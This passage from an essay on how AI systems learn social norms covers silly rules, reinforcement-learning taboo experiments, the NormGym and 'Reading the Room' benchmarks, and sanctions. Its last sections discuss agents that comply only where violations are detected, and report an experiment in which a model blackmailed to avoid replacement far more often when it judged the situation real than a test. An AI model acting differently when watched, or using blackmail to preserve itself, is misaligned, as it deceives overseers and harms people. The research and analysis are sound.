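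The best evidence that these are rules is how the village treats the only man who makes his arrows differently. His are 2.3 metres long, while other men's are at most 1.7, and he uses brightly coloured feathers. People mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. His isolation may have other causes, but the feathers clearly matter. Women use bright ones to make the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals, and the Awá associate them with spirits and ancestors. *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010), the ethnography behind the example, describes a deep relationship between the men and their arrows.

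### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else materially. Speed limits are important because they make accidents less likely for other road users. They call a rule silly if people enforce it even though compliance has no direct material benefit for anyone else, such as a dress code that requires a head covering. The rule need not seem silly to the people who follow it, and they may be deeply offended when someone breaks it.

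The care home might have a rule about napkins that serves no visible purpose. The staff fold them into triangles and tell off anyone who folds a square, although the shape makes no difference to how well the residents eat. The tray robot could save a few seconds per meal by leaving the napkins flat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that enforcing "silly rules", which serve no visible purpose, can be worth the effort because these rules let a group's members find out easily whether the group still enforces its rules in general.

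### How silly rules provide information

Their model builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory. A group has a fixed set of rules that everyone knows. Each interaction randomly matches a potential victim and a bystander, both group members, with a potential rule-breaker from outside the group. The rule that applies is also random. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers pay a small cost, c, in each interaction to signal that they are punishers. The rule-breaker complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise.

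If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the potential rule-breaker complies and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Before each interaction, they can leave the group and receive 0 from then on. Someone who leaves meets no more bystanders and so never gets a reason to come back. Leaving aside any losses from signalling, members do better on average by staying if more than half of the group are punishers.

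A silly interaction provides the same information about the group as an important one, but without the risk that a victim loses 1 if the bystander does not punish.

In this model, silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace any. The density of silly rules, d, is the share of interactions that they govern. The discount factor, γ, is what a payoff in the next interaction is worth compared with the same payoff now. To keep the total value of the important interactions the same at any density, the model adjusts the discount factor:

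γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and d is 0.8, then γ_d is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.98. Only one interaction in five is important, so a group with silly rules has five interactions in the time that a group without them has one, and each step into the future reduces a payoff by 2 per cent instead of 10. The important interactions are worth 10 times their average payoff in both groups, because 1/(1 − 0.9) (without silly rules) and 0.2/(1 − 0.98) (with them) both equal 10.

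The extra interactions reduce a member's uncertainty about the share of punishers. The model represents beliefs about this share with a Beta distribution. A newcomer who considers every share equally likely starts with a count of 1 for punishers and 1 for non-punishers, and adds 1 to the relevant count after meeting each bystander. The estimated share is the punisher count divided by the total. The table compares a newcomer who has met one bystander with one who has met five in the same time.

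| Bystanders met | Estimated share of punishers | Standard deviation | Probability that most members punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| One, a punisher | 0.67 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Five, of whom four are punishers | 0.71 | 0.16 | 89% |

A member who has observed five bystanders can still be misled. If 60 per cent of the members are punishers, there is a 32 per cent chance that most of the first five bystanders are not, compared with a 40 per cent chance that a single bystander is not. The advantage of having silly rules grows with time. After ten important interactions, a member of a group without silly rules has a 17 per cent chance of having met fewer punishers than non-punishers. In a group with silly rules, a member has met fifty bystanders by then, and the chance is 6 per cent.

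If signalling doesn't reduce members' payoffs, more silly rules are always better in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the density of silly rules, d, approaches 1, members lose almost nothing by not knowing the share of punishers in advance. In their proof, a member takes part in 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. At a density of 0.9999, the member watches 100 bystanders and expects only 0.01 important interactions.

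Signalling can easily cancel the benefit of punishment. In a group with 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, from an important interaction. Each member is the victim half the time, so the average gain is 0.1. If there are no silly rules, a punisher who loses 0.02 by signalling in every interaction keeps 0.08 of this. If the density of silly rules is 0.8, only one interaction in five is important, so the punisher loses 0.1 by signalling for each important interaction, which cancels the whole gain.

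### False alarms and real ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting. They first gave members a confident and correct belief that 60 per cent of the group were punishers. These members had little left to learn, so silly rules were only a burden. When the signalling cost was 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout.

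Next they simulated a false alarm. The share of punishers was still 60 per cent, but members were now as unsure of it as if they had met only two people. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75 per cent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived a period in which each member could expect 250 important interactions, though they shrank to about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before stabilising.

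In the last simulation, the alarm was justified because the share of punishers had fallen to 40 per cent. Members of such a group lose by staying, so a fast collapse counts as a success in the model. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed after a few important interactions per member, while groups with fewer took considerably longer. Real people have other options, such as trying to restore enforcement before giving up on the group.

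These results assume that a person who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. If the care home's staff tell each other off about napkins but say nothing when a colleague barges into a bedroom, a newcomer who judged the home by how staff enforce the napkin rule would badly overestimate how well it protects privacy. The model also leaves out the burden of following silly rules, such as the four hours a day that Awá men spend on arrows, because the potential rule-breakers are outsiders whose payoffs do not count.

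### Poisonous berries and a harmless taboo

In this model, members know from the start how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, dropped that assumption and trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning. Twelve agents learned together, eight at a time, in a small two-dimensional world with 24 colours of berry. Eating a berry earned 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then, the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it had great difficulty learning which colour was poisonous.

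Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In one condition, there were no taboos and firing never earned the shooter points. In another, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not, and any agent that hit it gained a net 15 points. A third condition added the same penalty for eating one harmless berry.

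Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With one taboo they did, because punishment came much sooner after eating the berry than the poison's effects did. Adding a second taboo, the silly rule, made them better still at avoiding the poison. But the group loses 20 points each time an agent hits an offender and 55 each time an agent hits an innocent. Köster and colleagues found that, after these losses, the group with the silly rule scored higher than the group without it only in the middle stages of learning.

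The journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations that had one taboo with 15 that had a second, silly one. The silly rule raised total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), though the sixth-period result is not significant after correcting for tests on ten periods.

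Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice at enforcement. The agents first stopped hitting innocent players and then got better at hitting offenders. They learned to leave the taboo berries alone only after that, because breaking a taboo isn't reliably punished until others can enforce it. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, but an agent has to learn to avoid each berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so the agents master enforcement sooner, and being punished reliably then leads them to avoid the poisonous berries.

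To check this, Köster and colleagues tested agents one at a time in a room that was empty except for one object. Agents trained with two taboos punished an offender faster and avoided the poisonous berry more. In populations with one taboo, more punishment early in training was associated with much less time spent poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in populations with two taboos (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance.

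The 2020 paper also reports that some populations with one taboo went back to hitting innocent players, while those with two did not. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more players, more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but these trends were uneven, and the benefit peaked at eight players.

The environment made enforcement unusually attractive. It supplied the taboos, marked every offender correctly and rewarded agents well for punishing, whereas people who correct a colleague often get no reward. The agents also had to learn how to move and aim. A new care assistant already knows how to show disapproval, and a language model has been trained on many descriptions of rebukes, so both need less practice. The explanation also does not require the second rule to be pointless. A taboo on a second poisonous berry should provide the same practice and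 prevent some poisoning, but the experiments did not include one.

The two studies also define important rules slightly differently. The 2018 definition requires a benefit to somebody else, so a taboo on the poisonous berry, which harms only the agent that eats it, would not count as important. Köster and colleagues count any direct effect on welfare.

### Other reasons for having such rules

Köster and colleagues accept that a benefit to the group does not explain why silly rules arose. If norms grow out of arbitrary conventions, as Leibo and colleagues hold, such rules may not need a special explanation. People in the home may fold triangles simply because people there once started objecting to squares.

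Some rules that look silly have a function that nobody has noticed. Many Native American peoples cook maize with ash or lime, which releases niacin and prevents a serious deficiency disease. According to Köster and colleagues, people who do this usually explain it only as their tradition. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied three villages in Fiji where pregnant women avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. These species are the most likely to carry dangerous toxins, which can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. From interviews with 75 women, they calculated that the rate of fish poisoning was 0.070 cases a year in ordinary adult life, 0.043 during pregnancy and 0.027 during breastfeeding. Many women avoid all fish in the first three months of pregnancy because of nausea, which might explain part of the drop, but the rate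 for the last 28 weeks was still only 0.048.

The same villages have food taboos without any such benefit. Between 13 and 37 per cent of the women also reported avoiding foods such as octopus and freshwater eel during pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich regard some of these taboos as by-products of how people think about food. An observer who saw a woman refuse both barracuda and octopus could not tell from her behaviour which refusal protected her.

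Other rules may serve as badges of membership. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* summarises a model by McElreath and colleagues in which people do better when they deal with others who share their norms, and choose partners by visible markers. If people also copy the norms and markers of successful neighbours, distinct groups form, each with its own marker. A badge can therefore be useful even if nobody punishes people for lacking it. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) gives the example of hostile groups, where a clear badge protects wearers from attack by their own side.

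A rule with no visible purpose may also be part of a ritual. *Religion and Morality* describes the theory that painful or expensive rituals are hard-to-fake evidence of commitment to the group. Participants may see a different purpose, one that outsiders miss. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025) reports that committed members consider the ritual very costly but expect greater benefits from it, especially supernatural ones.

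These explanations predict different kinds of rules. If silly rules mainly provide information about enforcement, they should take little effort to follow and come up often. A badge should be easy to see and different from the neighbours' badge, and a proof of commitment has to take a lot of effort. The Awá spend four hours a day on their arrows, which is a lot of effort for information, so the arrows fit the last two explanations better. The ethnographers interpret the eccentric man's arrows as a sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness", which is how people would treat a missing badge. The napkins fit the information explanation better, since folding a triangle takes seconds and the staff see the result at every meal. But several explanations can be true of the same rule.

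### What a builder can infer

A builder doesn't have to settle this debate to make a robot handle the napkins correctly. On every account, the household members may care about the rule, so the robot should represent it and normally follow it. Nobody can deduce such a rule from general principles, which is why Wynn and colleagues used invented silly rules in their tests. Objections from people in the home are better evidence of such a rule than its effects are.

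The robot should also record how much a breach would harm someone, separately from how strongly people demand compliance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes a system could otherwise make. It might expect all rules to vary equally from place to place, although silly rules can change for no reason and important ones usually don't. A robot that moves to another home should expect residents there to want privacy too, but have no firm expectation about napkins. The system might also treat every enforced rule as equally important. If half the staff are ill one evening and the robot can't do everything, it should skip folding napkins and still knock on residents' doors.

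It will often be unclear which rules are silly. In a September 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield used the example of face masks. Wearing one in the street would have broken an unwritten dress rule a year earlier, but by the time of the talk it served a serious purpose. The Fijian taboos show that a rule can have a function even when nobody can explain it. If the kitchen staff never serve one resident grapefruit and can't say why, the reason might be an old superstition or a drug interaction. The robot should treat such a rule as possibly important until someone who knows has checked.

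A rule can also have a purpose that is hard to defend. *Food taboos* describes groups in Papua New Guinea that forbid women fresh meat and certain fruits. It notes that many taboos there protect people from real or assumed dangers, but that some sections of society also use them to keep certain foods for themselves. The robot should therefore record who is burdened by a rule. Folding napkins takes the staff a few seconds each, whereas a custom of serving some residents last puts those residents at a disadvantage at every meal.

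Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what would happen if large numbers of machines ignored silly rules. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules, as they would in a group with fewer rules. If the robot leaves the napkins flat and nobody corrects it because it is a machine, a new assistant might take the silence as a sign that the staff no longer care about their rules. Neither study tested this, but the possibility is a reason for the robot to follow silly rules that take little effort, even when no one would mind if it broke them.

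None of this is a reason for a builder to invent more such rules. In the simulations, extra silly rules helped only when members were unsure about enforcement and signalling took very little effort, and they did harm when members already knew whether rules were enforced. In the berry experiments, the gain in total reward disappeared later in training. Both studies used simulated agents. A care home already has plenty of rules, and a manager who wants to know whether staff still uphold them would find it easier to watch what happens when someone enters a bedroom without knocking than to add new ones.

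## Testing whether a system has learned a norm or only copies behaviour

A robot that folds napkins into triangles may have learned that the staff demand triangles, or it may only be copying them. Watching it fold will not show which. The staff may also happen to wear blue gloves for the job, though nobody cares whether they do. If the gloves run out, a robot that only copies may stop folding, while one that has learned the norm will carry on without them.

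To tell whether a robot has learned a norm or only copies behaviour, an evaluator needs norms that the robot cannot already know. A robot that runs on a language model may knock on doors only because its training text described knocking. Invented silly rules avoid this problem, such as a rule that everyone in the dining room has to walk round the tables clockwise. The robot has to work out the rule from where people walk and who gets told off, because announcing it would test whether the robot follows instructions. The evaluator should then send the robot to a table that is closer by the anticlockwise route. A robot that has only memorised other people's routes may well take the shorter way.

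### Children copy needless steps, but not always

People over-imitate too, so copying alone does not show that a system has failed. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment, in which an adult shows a child how to get a reward and includes an action that contributes nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Most children then perform both actions. When a puppet then takes a turn and leaves out the needless action, children often criticise it, unprompted, for making a mistake. Keupp and colleagues infer that the children have learned how everyone should do the task, not just how to get the reward.

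Wynn and colleagues cite Kenward, Karlsson and Persson, who argued that norm learning explains over-imitation better than mistaken beliefs about causes do. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others in which preschool children copied fewer needless actions when copying meant a material loss. Children who treat a needless action as a norm can apparently still weigh it against other things.

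Some evidence suggests that people copy less selectively than this. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment copied needless actions at high rates. One theory that fits this result is that people copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. On either view, the better test of a machine is whether it stops copying a habit once it has evidence that nobody enforces it, or once the habit becomes burdensome.

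### A café with a hidden rule

Li and colleagues released NormGym, their test with invented norms, in November 2026. A newcomer enters a simulated café, laid out as a grid, and has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving by a door. Between six and ten agents are in the café at a time, and the same hidden norm applies to all of them. An agent can physically break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears beside it for one step. An agent gains 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for a violation, so breaking the norm never raises its score.

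The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. The other agents follow scripts and comply with the norm, except for one that ignores it so that the newcomer also sees some violations. At each step, the model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. After step 200, the guess is fixed, and the model uses it in three new episodes in the café and three in a different layout, such as a library or a bank. In all six episodes, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a model cannot comply by luck.

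The main measure, joint success, requires the newcomer to reach both goals without any violations. Counting violations alone would reward standing still. Li and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice on each norm. In the café, these networks waited on more than half of their steps, and some waited for an entire episode.

The table gives joint success in per cent. The number of norms in each family is in brackets.

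| Norm family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Walk round the room clockwise | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation (11) | Fill the seats from left to right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
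| All, same café | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| All, new layout | | 51.3 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The increase was largest for queues, from 20.8 to 91.7 per cent. Li and colleagues ran this control only with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 could clearly find its way around, since it completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, but how well it would follow a norm it was given is unknown.

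The human figure of 88 per cent in the table counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The figure was meant to show that people can do the task, and it does, but a typical person may do considerably worse.

Li and colleagues made the test easier by telling the models that a red cross marks a violation and that they should infer the norm. A robot in a care home is not told these things, and the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested mostly overlooked norms that nobody had mentioned. However, the scores probably underestimate what current models can do, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

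### Learning mostly from one's own penalties

Li and colleagues had a language model grade each of the newcomer's written guesses against the true norm. The guesses improved most after the newcomer itself violated the norm, less after it saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

In one NormGym episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different group. Shirt colours showed which group each agent belonged to. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without drawing a cross. The model kept its guess until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty. An unpunished breach is weak evidence against a norm where people seldom rebuke one another, but in NormGym a cross follows every breach. Even a model that expected a cross for only one breach in twenty should have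 given up the guess, because the probability of 173 unmarked breaches would then be about 1 in 7,000.

The design of the test may explain part of this pattern. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the model's running memory lists its own penalties but not those of other agents. A cross beside another agent appears only in the picture of the current step, so the model has no later record of the cross unless it mentioned it in its reasoning or its guess. The test design is a weaker explanation for why the models ignored compliant behaviour, because the memory did list the other agents' recent positions.

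Most human participants reported that they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. If models really need to offend people before they learn a norm, they are poorly suited to working in a care home.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of 50 norms and tested it on the other 17. The best combination of exercises they tried was choosing permissible moves and judging whether another agent's move would break the norm. This training raised joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 test episodes). The model's judgements of other agents' moves improved much more, from 53 per cent correct, barely above chance, to 84 per cent. But when it entered a community with an unfamiliar norm, its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what others did. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

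### A community of debaters

*Reading the Room*, which Wynn and colleagues released in October 2026, reaches the harsher conclusion that what looks like norm learning in language models is only imitation. In its experiment, a newcomer agent discusses difficult exam questions with two experienced agents and gets "No response." whenever it breaks a hidden rule. The experienced agents' reasoning makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, which gives it a reason to learn the rule. The newcomer works through 50 questions, mostly watching at first and taking part more and more often. The 48 hidden rules include adding a tick, ending with the invented word "klomble" and using the word "true" exactly twice.

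The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In most conditions it passed its draft to a normative module, which could run on a different model and edited the draft to fit the norm. This differs from the Normative Orchards module, which scored possible actions by whether the community would criticise them. Wynn and colleagues compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble past conversations, without formulating a rule.
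- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule and then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares the experienced agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal.
- The theory-of-mind module estimates what each experienced agent takes the rule to be, then combines these estimates with its own guess.

Even a newcomer running on a version of Claude Sonnet largely failed without a module. With a module, the results depended heavily on the design and the model. Direct Edit, the best design, followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Across the designs, modules running on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, and those on Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35 per cent.

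Success depended just as much on the rule. The modules followed rules for small insertions, such as a symbol or an emoji, 61 per cent of the time, but rules with an exact count only 17 per cent. When the norm was to begin messages with "gramblix", Direct Edit running on Qwen3 8B did so 62 per cent of the time, but when the word was "zorbax" it did so only 2 per cent of the time. The two rules differ only in the made-up word, so a system that had understood the first should have managed the second. Some of the failures may therefore come from trouble producing the required text rather than trouble learning the rule.

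To separate learning from copying, Wynn and colleagues gave individual experienced agents harmless quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one agent also writes in lower case and another uses exclamation marks. The better a module followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks, and many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind designs reduced the copying somewhat. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the theory-of-mind module identified it but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. In another, the norm was to include a star, but the contrastive module identified "velmish" instead.

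Copying quirks was a more serious failure under the theory-of-mind prompt than under Direct Edit. The Direct Edit prompt asked the model to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts and did not mention norms or refusals, so a model that copied quirks was following the prompt. The theory-of-mind prompt asked for features that appear in *every* experienced agent's messages, so including a quirk that only one of those agents had was an error of inference.

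### Making copying expensive

Wynn and colleagues then adapted the experiment in which children copied less when copying had a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. They also replaced the small quirks with long ones, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer or the norm.

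Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply for almost every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, lost more than half of each. The modules that had copied the most before had the largest losses, so Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying where children would have stopped.

This is probably right, but the comparison changed how conspicuous the quirk was as well as its length. A sonnet stands out much more than an emoji, so newcomers may copy it more often or find the real norm harder to notice in the transcripts, even when there is no penalty for length. A cleaner experiment would keep the long quirks and compare newcomers with a word limit to newcomers without one.

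### Why the two studies disagree about imitation

Li and colleagues also tested for copying, and concluded that simple imitation does not generally explain their models' success. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. Depending on the norm, the agents paused after every move or all left by the same door. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door, and for one of them it treated the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way.

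One explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than those running the modules in the debates. Its puzzle was also harder in one respect, because a habit that everyone shares looks more like a norm than one agent's quirk does. However, Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already solved perfectly, so the test does not show how much an extra habit would interfere with a norm it found difficult. Strength also did not protect the models in the debates from copying, since those that followed the norm best copied most.

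The sanctions probably matter more. In the café, a red cross appears immediately and refers to one move. The "No response." in the debates refers to a whole message, and any feature of that message might be to blame. The newcomer in the debates also never sees anyone else receive a refusal, because the experienced agents always comply. Copying is also easier in the debates, since language models continue text in the style of earlier examples by default and adding a star takes no effort. A newcomer in the café has its own destination and cannot reach it by repeating other agents' moves.

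The studies also measure different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a quirk, whereas harmless copying does not lower the joint success score. A newcomer that paused after every move would take longer but could still score 100 per cent. The written guesses give better evidence of unnecessary rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent had no basis in the norm and another 29 per cent merely restated the instructions. In one case, it described a bent queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. A robot with such beliefs would not offend anyone, but it would take detours and avoid chairs that anyone may use.

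On this evidence, the studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Strong models can often find an enforced rule when a clear sanction follows every breach, but they tend to add rules of their own. NormGym provides no evidence on whether they could find an enforced rule from silence alone. Much disapproval in a care home is closer to silence than to a red cross, so the debates are the better guide to that part of the robot's job, even though they used weaker models.

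### A checklist for an evaluator

Someone testing the tray robot, or any system that has to fit into a group, could combine the best features of both studies and add what they left out.

1. Give the system the norm and run the same test again. If it still fails, the problem lies in carrying out the rule, and its other scores reveal little about learning. This control matters most for rules that are awkward to follow, such as using a word exactly twice.

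2. Add habits that nobody enforces. Some should belong to one person and some to the whole group. Count how often the system copies each habit, as well as how often it keeps the norm, and read its stated rules for inventions. Then make the same habits costly and see whether the copying stops.

3. Have the system learn only from other people. It should watch them comply, break the norm and receive sanctions, without being able to act itself, and its memory should record their sanctions as fully as it would record its own. Afterwards, ask it to judge what somebody else does, as the children judged the puppet.

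4. Move it to an unfamiliar setting where the easiest course of action breaks the norm, and don't let it learn anything further there. The café shows why this is necessary. One type of network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch succeeded in 44 per cent of episodes with access norms in the café where it had practised, but in only 8 per cent elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.4 per cent on the same norms in both places.

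5. Change the norm without announcing it, and measure how long the system takes to notice. Both studies kept each norm fixed while the newcomer was learning it. The stronger models in NormGym formed most of their guess within the first 50 steps and improved it little after that, although they continued to receive penalties. A robot that learned in this way might go on following the old customs for weeks after a new manager had changed them.

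## Relying on sanctions to secure compliance

A tray robot could pass every test on that checklist and still barge into bedrooms when it is behind with the lunches, because knowing a norm does not give it a reason to comply. Hadfield and Weingast's theory suggests providing a reason by penalizing violations and relying on the robot to avoid the penalty.

### The case for avoiding disapproval

The main attraction of relying on sanctions is that nobody has to reprogram the robot when the rules change. If a deaf resident moves in and the staff start flicking the light switch by her door instead of knocking, a robot with a fixed rule will keep knocking, while one that predicts and avoids disapproval will change after a complaint or two. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have the robot judge an act by the reward its designer wrote and count any predicted punishment against it.

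They admit, however, that the external penalties people face seem hard to transfer to AI. A frown won't deter a robot unless somebody has designed the robot to treat it as a penalty.

### What a sanction is for a machine

Four things might serve as sanctions, and they do not all fall on the machine.

| Sanction | Who bears the cost | When it can affect the system's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The system, as a lower score | Before deployment, or when the developer retrains it |
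| Lost business | The owner | If the owner has made income one of its goals |
| Exclusion by other agents | The system, if its task needs their help; otherwise the owner or nobody | While it is working on that task |
| Revoked certificate | The owner, and the system if it can no longer do its task | If it plans far enough ahead |

A training penalty changes the robot's weights so that the penalised act becomes less likely, whether or not the robot feels anything. But a robot that barges in next year, after training has ended, does not receive that penalty. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a deployed model, unlike an employee, has no lasting interests that a later punishment could affect.

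Lost business mostly hurts people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's example, the retailer loses sales if other firms avoid its agent.

Exclusion can directly reduce an AI system's performance. In the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer that broke the hidden rule got no help with its exam questions. A newcomer without a normative module kept breaking the rule despite losing this help, and its accuracy stalled below 30 per cent, well short of its accuracy in a control condition where the other agents always shared their reasoning. A sanction therefore deters only a system that can connect it to the violation.

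Certificates now verify the identity of websites, and the issuer can revoke them after a security breach. The essay suggests that they could also certify an AI agent's conduct. Revocation would stop the robot from working, which would cost the care home money. But a robot that plans only to the end of its round would not take into account a revocation next month.

Owners may also prefer not to build sanctions in. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that a sanction could make them miss business opportunities, and expresses doubt that threats will deter AI agents whose motives differ greatly from those of people and companies.

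### Measuring competence and compliance

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives normative competence and normative compliance separate formal measures. It describes a normative environment as θ = (C, σ, π*):

- C labels each action in each situation as permissible (0) or punishable (1).
- σ gives the probabilities of the various ways others respond when they observe a violation.
- π* is the pattern of behaviour that results, in which no agent can do better by deviating alone.

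A newcomer does not know θ, so it assigns probabilities to the possible environments and updates them from feedback, much as the newcomer to the dining room did with phones. Its reward combines material gains with the sanctions it expects.

Competence compares this newcomer with an agent that knows θ from the start. If V(π, θ) is the total reward that a policy π can expect in environment θ, and μ is the distribution of environments the newcomer might enter, the condition can be written as

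average over μ of [V(informed agent, θ) − V(newcomer, θ)] ≤ ε

The smaller ε is, the more competent the newcomer. If newcomers can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, none of them can reduce ε to zero.

Compliance has a different measure, sanction regret, which is the number of punishable actions the agent takes beyond those in π*, with later actions counting for less:

SR = expected Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ) under the agent's policy − the same sum under π*

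Here sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The sum includes violations that nobody noticed. If π* involves no barging in and the robot barges into 30 bedrooms unseen, its sanction regret is 30 before discounting, even if nobody complains.

The two measures should rarely differ while the norms are in equilibrium, because nobody gains by breaking them. They differ when a machine has opportunities that existing enforcement was not designed to handle, and the essay predicts that AI systems will have such opportunities. Sanction regret is also hard to measure outside a simulation. NormGym can count every violation because the program marks them all, but a care home has no record of the violations that nobody noticed.

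### The arithmetic of getting caught

Suppose a robot gains 10 points from the time it saves by entering without knocking, and loses 50 if someone complains (both numbers are invented). If a violation draws a complaint with probability p, the expected penalty is 50p. A robot that only maximizes its expected points will knock when 50p is more than 10, which means when p is above 20 per cent. At 5 per cent the expected penalty is only 2.5 points, so the robot enters without knocking and gains 7.5 points on average.

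Predicting complaints more accurately can make this robot behave worse. Suppose violations draw complaints 45 per cent of the time near the nurses' station and 5 per cent at the far end of the corridor, and the robot makes 50 visits to each area. If it has only the average rate, 25 per cent, it knocks everywhere, because the expected penalty of 12.5 points exceeds the gain from not knocking. If it can distinguish the two areas, it knocks near the station and enters without knocking at the far end. Over the 100 visits it commits 50 violations but draws only two or three complaints, so a manager who sees only the complaints will think it nearly always knocks. It earns 375 points more than it did using the average, so its competence has risen, but its sanction regret has gone from 0 to 50.

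A robot that follows norms only to avoid sanctions may learn to avoid only the violations that people notice. If it knocks on a resident's door while already pushing it open, anyone listening in the corridor will be satisfied, even though the resident has had no chance to answer.

Baum and colleagues argue that training can reward this kind of conduct. In their example, an agent negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private messages it handles. One version of the agent always complies, and another complies only where a disclosure would be detected. When training would detect a disclosure, neither version discloses anything, and they score the same. When training scores the negotiation but would not detect a disclosure, the second version can disclose a private message to rescue a stalled deal and score higher. Unscored negotiations have no effect on training. So training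 never favours the version that always complies and sometimes favours the other, especially if it rewards a finished task much more than an honest report that the task cannot be done.

Baum and colleagues' argument concerns what rewards select for. They do not claim that every trained model complies only when watched. They accept that a bias towards simple policies could favour constant compliance, since a robot that always complies never has to estimate who is watching. They also exempt training on examples or explanations of norms from their claim about prices, because such training attaches no penalty to violations. Their subtitle's claim that alignment training "cannot instill norms" therefore goes further than their argument.

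### How models behave when they suspect a test

By this calculation, a sanction-avoider will behave better when it thinks somebody is checking, and some models do. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, cited by Baum and colleagues, models worked in simulated companies where harmful acts such as blackmail were the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. When Claude Opus 4 first had to judge whether the situation was a test, it committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 per cent of those it judged a test. However, the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

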